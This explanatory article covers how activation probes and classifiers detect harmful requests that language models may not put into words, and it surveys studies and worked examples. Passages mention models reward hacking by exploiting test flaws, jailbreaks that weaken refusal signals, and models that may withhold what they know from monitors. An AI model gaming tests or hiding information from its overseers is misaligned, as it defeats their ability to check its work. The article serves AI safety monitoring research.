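# Detecting harmful categories that a language model cannot describe in words

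## What it means for a model to detect a harm it cannot describe

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. While it processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers, which can carry information that never appears in its reply. Researchers can train a small classifier on those numbers to sort messages into harmful and harmless ones. Sometimes the classifier sorts a message correctly when the model, asked about the same message in plain language, answers wrongly or not at all. In that case, the numbers differ between harmful messages and the rest, but the model does not put the difference into words. It is an open question how often this happens with harmful content, and whether the model is ever unable to describe the difference.

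Much of the oversight of AI systems relies on reading what they write. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and that many of the properties this depends on are weakening. Content filters start from categories that people have already named. For example, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 classifiers for harms such as racial hate and employment scams. Both methods could miss a harm that nobody has named and that the model does not mention.

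### Activations, probes and verbal reports

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a running list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models, the stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, while at the last layer one fixed calculation turns it into a prediction of the next token. The layers in between interpret the text. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position.

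A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one, they collect messages, label each as harmful or harmless, run them through the model and save the activation from a chosen layer. The usual probe then computes a score

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights (one for each number in x) and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until harmful messages tend to score high and harmless ones low. A probe trained for this purpose is a harm probe.

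A working probe shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may only be detecting what is obvious from the words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes to detect whether a model's written security analysis contained certain steps. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that saw only the text. A probe has to beat this kind of text-only baseline before anyone can credit the activations with adding something.

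A verbal report is the model's answer to a question about a text, a category or itself, such as "Yes, this message is a scam". A verbal report about the model's own internal state or behaviour, like "I noticed the scam but left it out of my summary", is also a self-report.

### Four situations that look like silence

Suppose a messaging company uses a model to check messages between strangers. One message offers a student £200 if she lets a payment "pass through" her bank account. This is how criminals recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. The model allows the message without flagging it.

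A model may have no representation of the category. Nothing in its activations then separates money mule recruitment from ordinary talk about money, so a probe cannot detect it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a case like this with a harmless task. The researchers gave models a list of moves on a grid and a stated end position, and asked whether the position was right. On paths too long for the model to follow, a probe ranked a correct position above an incorrect one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better methods of reading activations would not help in such a case, though better training might.

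Alternatively, a model may represent the category even though its answers do not reflect it. Villuri and colleagues found this too. They asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises, after making half of the conclusions invalid with a single edit each. The model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The information was also present in the scores that the model gives every candidate word before choosing one. The gap between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time, although YES scored higher for all of them. When the researchers moved the cut-off by one fitted number, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. So a probe can help in this situation, but other methods may help too.

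The model might also be able to say what is wrong with the message but refuse to say it or conceal it, perhaps because training or an instruction discourages the subject. The information may still be present in the activations, so a probe can help here too. However, reading the model's written reasoning as well as its answer may be enough. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a misleading hint had influenced models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor that read only the final answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning text admitted the influence. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer admitted it, and the paper suggests monitoring activations for these. It is hard to tell from text alone whether those models were withholding something or were unable to report it.

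Finally, the model may have a concept for which there is no word. For instance, it might represent in a similar way all messages in which a stranger does someone a series of small favours to make a later demand hard to refuse, a tactic with no settled name in English. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts that people lack. Their example is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players and may have rested on a pattern no human had identified. They also grant that a long description might be possible for any concept, so a concept that has no word may still be describable.

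A probe can detect an unnamed category only if someone supplies labelled examples of it, which requires a person who can recognise the cases even without a name for them. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains in *what are probing classifiers* that probes find only properties that people think to look for and have labelled data for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists a clear policy and a dedicated evaluation, as well as training data, as requirements for each new kind of harm.

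Inventing a word may not solve the problem either. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and trained it to stand for one-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one it gave was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, so the synonym worked on the model, though no human reader would have understood it.

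### Three tasks that "describe" can mean

Describing a harm can mean at least three things. The model can answer yes or no when asked whether a particular message is harmful. It can name the category of harm, such as "money-mule recruitment". Or it can state the rule its judgements follow, for example, that the sender offers a reward for receiving someone else's money and passing it on. Stating the category or rule behind one's own classifications is called articulation.

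Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found that a model could classify text by rules it could not state. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to sort short strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On ten kinds of rule, it sorted over 90% of new strings correctly, including strings designed to cause mistakes. When asked to state the rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds. In a related test with examples in the prompt and no extra training, GPT-4 stated 72% of the rules, compared with 7% for GPT-3. A failure to state a rule is therefore specific to the model and the test, and a newer model may succeed.

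A model can fail to name a concept it still recognises. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave models definitions and asked for the word. For the belief that a country should run its foreign relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It still picked the right word, "unilateralism", from four options however the researchers ordered them, and it produced the word in 20 tries out of 20 when told that it begins with "u". When the researchers rejected its wrong answer, asked again and let it report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word. Across the models they tested, such self-reports did not distinguish words a model could still recognise from words it could not. "I don't know" is therefore poor evidence about which of the four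 situations a model is in.

Of the three tasks, judging a single item requires the least of the model, because it only has to answer yes or no. Failing this task is therefore stronger evidence of detection without description than only failing to explain a rule. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much elicitation was tried, meaning efforts to get the answer out of the model, such as varied prompts, worked examples and further training. In the "unilateralism" case, a single letter was enough to elicit the answer.

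### When the probe and the words disagree

The verbal report is the model's answer when someone asks whether a message is harmful. Combining it with the probe's result gives four possible outcomes. The examples in the table are invented and all concern money-mule recruitment.

| | Verbal report succeeds | Verbal report fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | A message offers a student £200 to receive a payment and forward it. The probe flags it, and the model answers that it is an attempt to recruit a money mule. | A new online friend asks someone to "look after" some money for a week. The probe flags the message, and the model calls it an ordinary favour. |
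| **Probe fails** | The offer is spread over forty friendly messages. The probe, trained on single messages, gives the conversation a low score, and the model identifies the scheme when asked. | The offer is in slang that arose after the model's training. The probe gives it a low score, and the model takes it for a joke about football. |

The top right cell matters most here, and figures for all four cells exist for at least one harmless task. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could classify requests by what they would require, such as whether fulfilling them would change something in the outside world, as booking a flight does. Of 920 requests, only the probes were right on 29.6%, and only the model's verbal answer was right on 3.6%. Both were right on about 64% and neither on about 2%. The comparison favoured the probes, which had learned from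 1,600 labelled examples while the model saw four in its prompt, so Choo and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the models could never give the right labels.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) found the opposite imbalance when it tested whether models could predict the ingredients they would leave out of recipes. The model's verbal answer was more accurate than any probe.

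A case in the top right cell has several possible causes, and telling them apart takes further tests. The representation may not have affected the answer, the model may have withheld the information, or it may have lacked a word for the category. In the bottom right cell, both tests would fail if the model had no representation of the category, but they could also fail if the information were in another layer or in a form that a simple probe cannot use.

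### Measuring a detector

"Succeeds" and "fails" are clear enough for one message, but measuring a detector's performance over many messages requires a metric, and the choice of metric affects the comparison. Suppose a probe gives four harmful messages scores of 9, 8, 6 and 4, and five harmless ones scores of 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1.

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four harmful messages and five harmless ones make 20 pairs. The harmful messages that scored 9 and 8 rank above all five harmless ones, the one that scored 6 ranks above four, and the one that scored 4 ranks above three. The harmful message therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

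To act on the scores, the company has to choose a threshold. If it flags every message that scores 6 or more, it catches three of the four harmful messages and wrongly flags one harmless message, the one scoring 7. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags. Here it is one in five, or 20%.

Suppose the company also asks the model about each message, and the model answers "harmful" for two of the four harmful messages and one of the five harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is 20%, the same as the probe's, so the comparison is fair. The probe catches three harmful messages and the verbal report catches two. If the company had set the probe's threshold at 4, the probe would have caught all four, but its false-alarm rate would have been 40%, and part of its lead would have come from flagging more messages, harmful or not. Comparing two detectors when both are set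 to flag the same share of harmless items is called comparing them at a matched false-alarm rate.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later used on. Suppose the company opens its service to small businesses, whose messages often mention payments, and every score rises by 3. The order of the messages has not changed, so AUROC is still 0.85. But the harmless messages now score 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4, so the old threshold of 6 flags three of the five, tripling the false-alarm rate to 60%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that when developers update a model but keep the old probe and threshold, the false-alarm rate similarly changes while AUROC changes little.

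A shift can also damage the ranking itself, which no new threshold can repair. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that harm probes trained on short texts did not carry over to long ones.

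## How probes and classifiers read harm from activations

The harms a probe detects depend on its labelled examples, the activations it uses, how it combines those activations across the text, its training and its threshold.

### Choosing the examples

The number of examples the messaging company would need to build a probe for money-mule recruitment depends on the method. Latent Guard, a detector described below, needs only 200 requests. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a 2025 study from Anthropic) used about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts, following a document that sets out which content is allowed.

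The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If the company's harmless messages never mention bank accounts, the probe may learn to flag any message that does. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so they included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a past data breach worked. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled these.

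Examples written by a model can contain accidental clues, as Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). Their bioweapons classifier learned to treat requests for academic formatting, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers", as a sign that a prompt was harmless, because such requests were more common among the harmless examples. The researchers then made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, adding a different formatting request to each version. The classifier rated almost all of the 900 prompts harmless.

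### Choosing a layer and a position

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each layer produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token. A 100-token message therefore produces 3,200 activations, and a simple probe uses one of them.

One way to choose the layer is to train a probe on each layer and keep the layer whose probe works best on examples it wasn't trained on. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this by splitting their examples into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part had been used for testing. Google used a layer from the middle of the model.

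The position matters because a language model processes text from left to right. The activation at a token can carry information about that token and the tokens before it, but not the ones after it. In "I'll give you £200 if you forward a payment", the activation at "£200" cannot reflect the words "forward a payment". The model has processed the whole request only when it reaches the last token.

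Between the request and the reply, a few template tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because the model has already processed the request.

### Combining many tokens

A probe can also use every token in a message by combining them, which is called pooling. Averaging is the simplest method, but it works badly on long texts. Suppose a probe scores each token from 0 to 1. If two neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token conversation score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.002.

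Cunningham and colleagues used a running average instead:

EMA_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

Here s_t is the score of token t, and the running average starts at 0. In the example, the average rises to 0.5 at the first of the two tokens and to 0.75 at the second, then falls. Its highest value, 0.75, becomes the score for the whole conversation, however long it is.

However, a longer text offers more chances for a false peak. Google measured both problems on prompts padded with computer code, many close to a million tokens long. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99.13% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless prompts. With the running average, the probe missed 1.73% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 13.55% of the harmless prompts.

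Google's preferred design learns how much weight to give each token, calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. It missed 3.03% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.23% of the harmless prompts, although Google had trained it only on shorter texts. Training a different probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried ending each prompt with a question about whether it contained harmful biological information, then reading the activation at the end of the question. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information in one place. This method performed about as well as the running average but took more compute, because the model had to process the question.

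### Training the probe

The most common probe uses logistic regression on one layer. It converts the score w · x + b into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the message is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training looks for the values of w and b that make the following loss as small as possible, on average, across the examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

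The label y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. A score of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88 that the message is harmful. The loss is then 0.13 if the message is harmful and 2.13 if it is harmless, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance, so researchers often add a penalty for large weights, as Mishra and colleagues did.

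The difference of class means is simpler. Researchers average the activations of the harmful examples to get μ₊, average those of the harmless examples to get μ₋, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The result is a direction that points from the harmless average to the harmful one. If b makes the midpoint between the averages score zero, the probe flags every message whose activation is closer to the harmful average. Suppose activations have just two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Then w is (3, 0), and the second number doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both classes. The midpoint of the first number is 2.5, so a message with activation (3, 5) scores 3 × (3 − 2.5) = 1.5, and the probe flags it.

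Both methods produce a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. Some researchers instead train a small neural network on the activations. This network can also learn combinations, such as two activations that indicate harm only when both are high.

### Setting the threshold

If one message in 10,000 is an attempt to recruit a money mule, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every real attempt. To account for this when choosing its threshold, Google gave a given rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much weight as the same rate of missed attacks. It gave the least weight to false alarms on harmless security questions, because it considered some of those acceptable.

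A developer can also set two thresholds, in an arrangement called a cascade. The system lets a message through if it scores below the lower threshold, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model for a check that is slower and uses more compute.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe trained to detect harm might instead detect that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. They located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless requests, then checked which cluster the activations for the mistakes were closer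 to.

At the last token of the request, requests tended to group by whether they were harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them. In a post about the paper, Zhao and colleagues explain that they compared these positions because removing the template tokens had made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens. Mishra and colleagues found the same division across 15 models from four developers.

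Clusters alone do not show that the model uses the information. To test whether it does, Zhao and colleagues calculated the difference of class means at the last token of the request and added it to the models' activations while they processed harmless requests, a method called steering. The models began to refuse, but steering with a refusal direction had the same effect, so the result did not distinguish this direction from the refusal direction.

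The researchers then added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can therefore affect what the model says about harm, at least when researchers strengthen it artificially.

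A reader of the post objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing a request. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow, and that it may produce words typical of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

They also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Both results suggested that a detector could catch harmful requests that the model would accept.

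### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to do this. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each layer, Latent Guard compares the activation at the last token of the request with the harmful average and the harmless average at that layer, then averages the differences:

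score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

Here h is the request's activation at the layer. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is 0 or more. For example, take a model with two layers and activations of two numbers:

| | Request | Harmful average | Harmless average | Similarity to harmful | Similarity to harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
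| Layer 2 | (3, 4) | (6, 8) | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In layer 1, the similarity to the harmful average is (4 × 0 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. In layer 2, the harmful average is twice as long as the request's activation but points in the same direction, so the similarity is 1. The two differences average 0.1, so Latent Guard flags the request, although it would not have done so based on layer 1 alone.

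According to Mishra and colleagues, who rebuilt the detector, its averages come from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. Because harm and refusal coincide completely in the detector's training data, only the choice of position favours detecting harm over detecting refusal.

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on requests that had got past a model's safety training. It flagged 75% of those that used persuasion against Alibaba's Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 17.8%. But a detector that flagged everything would score 100% here, so these figures mean little without the false-alarm rate. Mishra and colleagues compared detectors at a matched false-alarm rate and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

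### One direction or many

Latent Guard treats harm as a single category. Shah and colleagues examined whether different harms have different directions, using their 55 probes for separate harms in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts of one kind and ten harmless prompts that were the same for every probe. The probes classified about 90% of held-out prompts correctly.

Each probe's list of weights is a direction. The researchers combined the 55 directions and counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of their total variation, measured by squared size. They call this number the effective rank. For example, the effective rank is 1 if three independent directions account for 96%, 3% and 1% of the total, and 3 if they account for 60%, 30% and 10%.

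The 55 probes' weight vectors had an effective rank of 1 in every layer but one. If the vectors had equal norms, this would mean that they typically lay within about 13 degrees of a single shared direction. Shah and colleagues also listed the ten highest-scoring words for each of several probes. The weapons and data theft probes shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax" and "spokesman".

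This result leads to a prediction about harms that the probe has never seen. Suppose messages of a new kind shift the model's activations by an average amount d, compared with harmless messages. The average score then changes by

w · d = |w| |d| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the shift. If the new harm lies close to the shared direction, cos θ is near 1 and the probe should detect it. At 60 degrees, the shift in the score is half as large, and at 90 degrees there is none. A low-rank subspace therefore predicts that a probe trained on some harms will catch others, provided that the new ones resemble the 55. The same geometry predicts that the probe will be poor at identifying which harm it has found, because nearly all harms raise the same score.

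There are reasons to doubt how far the prediction holds. Shah and colleagues combined their probes into one detector and tested it on harmful prompts from another collection and on school maths problems. Its accuracy averaged 65% across layers, compared with 50% for guessing. Because all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, part of the shared direction may just separate those ten from everything else. Other directions also carried the information. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained, accuracy was still about 87%.

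Two other studies found more variation between harms. Zhao and colleagues report in their post that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (2026), an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace found directions for seven harms in an open model, using up to 1,000 prompts for each. The seven directions shared a component but remained distinct, and the one for privacy violations was furthest from the rest. A probe trained only on the other six harms would have had less signal for detecting privacy violations. The three studies used different models, methods and amounts of data, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

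### Performance of recent detectors

Probes appeal to AI companies mainly because they take little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, concentrating on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The probe with the running average performed better than a classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the main model, and worse than one that uses 9%. The probe that averaged over all tokens performed worse than even the smallest classifier. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier worked better than any probe, and about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the main model.

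Google compared its probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. On its weighted measure, the preferred probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

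Probes remain weak against deliberate attacks. Google's preferred probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks. When Google had a Gemini model hide each attack inside a story, the probe missed 42.46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Cunningham and colleagues did not test their probes against people trying to defeat them.

High scores on standard tests can therefore be misleading. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports results for small neural networks trained on the last token's activation in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The networks scored 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, three collections of harmful and harmless text. Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3% on AEGIS 2.0.

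However, Khatri and colleagues used only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, not its adversarial ones, so the 99.1% does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. They also trained and tested on prompts from the same collections. They compared their networks with published scores for other detectors instead of a text-only baseline trained on the same prompts, so the scores cannot show how much the activations added.

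Probes can monitor what a model does as well as what users ask for. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined reward hacking in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts across three open models and three sets of tasks, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution.

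Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of class means on simple, made-up examples of code. To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that scored highly on it. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another was about a program that hid information in images to cheat at a task. Neither passage resembles the code examples on the surface, which suggests that the direction represents something broader. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when checking the written reasoning.

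### Detectors without training

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result back to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples.

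Either a Claude agent or a simple search for similar text chose each neuron. The available information included the passages that most activate each neuron, automatic descriptions of those passages, and the results of the J-lens, a method that lists words an activation tends to make the model say later. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

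The choice depends on how well the available information captures what a neuron does, and descriptions can miss it. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

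### What people have to supply

All these detectors depend on someone having a harm in mind. To train a probe, people have to supply examples, or instructions for generating them, and decide what the category includes. Google's experts, for example, had to decide that explaining a past data breach is harmless but explaining how to break into a database is not. Using a neuron requires no labels, but someone still has to describe the harm so that a person or an agent can search for a matching neuron.

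The messaging company could train a probe on examples of a harm that has no name, such as the tactic of small favours, but it would need to describe the harm before it could find a suitable neuron.

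## Whether harm probes read wording, a planned refusal or harm itself

When a probe flags a money-mule message that the model describes as an ordinary favour, the probe may be relying on phrases like "bank account", which a text-only classifier could also use. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model detected harm that it did not report. On other messages, the probe may be detecting that the model is about to refuse. A planned refusal is an internal state, but it appears in the reply a moment later, so the probe adds only an early warning.

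If a probe is detecting neither wording nor a planned refusal, the activations may contain a judgement of harm that goes beyond the text. Everything a model computes about a message comes from the text and the model's training, so "beyond the text" here means only that a separate classifier trained on the same examples could not extract the same information from the words.

Mishra and colleagues worked out what each explanation predicts:

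| Test | Wording | Planned refusal | Judgement beyond the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with text-only classifiers trained on the same examples | They tie | No clear prediction | The probe wins |
| Look at requests that one model refuses and another answers | Scores do not follow each model's own choice | Scores follow each model's own choice | Scores do not follow each model's own choice |
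| Compare the probe with the model's refusals at a matched false-alarm rate | The probe catches as many harmful requests or fewer | The probe can catch more | The probe catches more |
| Train on more examples labelled for harm | Helps, up to the level of a good text classifier | Hurts | Helps |

### How much the words give away

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones, and was more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same two collections.

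The researchers then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that counts how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) appears in each class. It used only the text, not the model's activations, and its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. On tests this easy, using activations can improve accuracy very little.

The probes did far worse on harmful requests from two collections they had not been trained on, AdvBench and HarmBench, detecting between 0% and 43.4% of them depending on the model and the training data. They still classified most requests in a new harmless collection correctly, which means they labelled most requests harmless whether or not they were. The drop in detection could come from a shift in all the scores, from a failure to score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, or from both, and accuracy at a single threshold cannot separate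 these causes.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to remove the original structure, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. Single words also triggered the probes, which flagged 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

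The choice of layer made little difference. Even in the first layer, where activations encode little more than the tokens themselves, probes were 94–98% accurate on familiar collections.

These results show what the probes learned from particular examples, not what the activations contain. The training data had no harmless requests structured like harmful ones, so structure was a reliable clue to harm. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether better examples help, using pairs of requests with the same topic and similar phrasing, where one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. An example is adapting a malicious program for an attack versus analysing one during an authorised investigation.

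Probes trained on ordinary collections had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad test, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, they flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests and 69–99% of the harmless ones. Text-only classifiers also got worse. When Schwarz trained on labelled pairs instead, the activations of all three models he tried separated the two kinds of request. The ordinary training examples could be classified without that information, so the original probes had not learned to use it.

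### High scores from an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace calculated their harm directions in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The first checkpoint was saved before training began, so its weights are random and it cannot have learned anything about harm. The directions calculated in that checkpoint still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of around 0.9.

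Even a model with random weights gives different tokens different activations, so a weighted sum of those activations can pick out words that are common in the harmful examples, much as the naive Bayes classifier does.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test requests in different vocabulary. For some harms, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations it stayed near 1, even in the untrained model, so the rewriting must have left other clues in place.

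The result changed on the test sets from *False Sense of Security* in which harmful and harmless requests share a sentence structure. AUROC was near chance for the untrained model and generally rose during training, as expected if the model is learning something about harm. When the harmless requests were the rephrased ones, high scores reappeared early in training because the two classes again differed in structure.

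Maruyama and Pace also tested steering by adding directions from several checkpoints to the finished model's activations. The earliest directions either made its output incoherent or failed to control its refusals reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards changed the refusal rate more predictably. This suggests that the finished model has a direction related to harm that affects its behaviour. A high AUROC on an ordinary test is not evidence of such a direction, because a model that has learned nothing can produce the same score.

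### Asking the same models directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of their models directly whether requests were harmful. They told each model to answer "Yes" if a request was harmful, unethical or illegal, or encouraged wrongdoing, and "No" if it was safe. The table compares the models' answers with the probes' results on HarmBench, where every request is harmful. The probes in the two columns were trained on harmful examples from different collections.

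| Model | Requests the model called harmful | Requests flagged by the probe trained on BeaverTails | Requests flagged by the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.5% | 29.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.5% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

The models were not simply answering "Yes" to everything. On two harmless collections, they answered "No" at least 99.8% of the time.

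Here, verbal reports succeeded where probes failed, the opposite of what we would expect if the models represented more about harm than they could put into words. The models computed their answers from their own activations, so the information must have been there by the time they answered. Either the probes missed it, or it became usable only after the model had read the question. In both cases, the probes' failure is weak evidence about what the models could represent.

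This evidence is narrow, however, because Wang and colleagues asked the question only about four collections of plain requests, in which the harmful ones are mostly easy to recognise. They did not include the harmless lookalikes that had misled the probes. The prompt also gave the models a short definition of harm, while the probes had to infer one from examples. A model could judge obvious harms correctly and still miss subtle ones.

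A model that helps with a harmful request might still label it harmful if asked. Most studies of harm probes, including the one by Mishra and colleagues, compare the probe with the model's behavior rather than with its answers about harm.

### Separating harm from a planned refusal

Mishra and colleagues tested whether probes detect harm or a planned refusal by using requests on which models disagree. They studied 15 models and 38 activation-based detectors, including versions of Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions designed to detect refusal. Half of the detectors used the last token of the request, and the other half used the last template token before the reply.

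Take two models, A and B, and only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's detector when its task is to predict A's refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both detectors respond to the same feature of the requests, such as alarming words, they rank the requests in the same order. Because B refuses the requests that A answers, the better this order predicts A's refusals, the worse it predicts B's. The two AUROCs then add up to 1, and Π is 0. If each detector follows its own model's decision, both AUROCs are high and Π is positive.

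An invented example with four requests shows the difference:

| Request | Refused by | Score from A's detector | Score from B's detector, if it responds only to wording | Score from B's detector, if it follows B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
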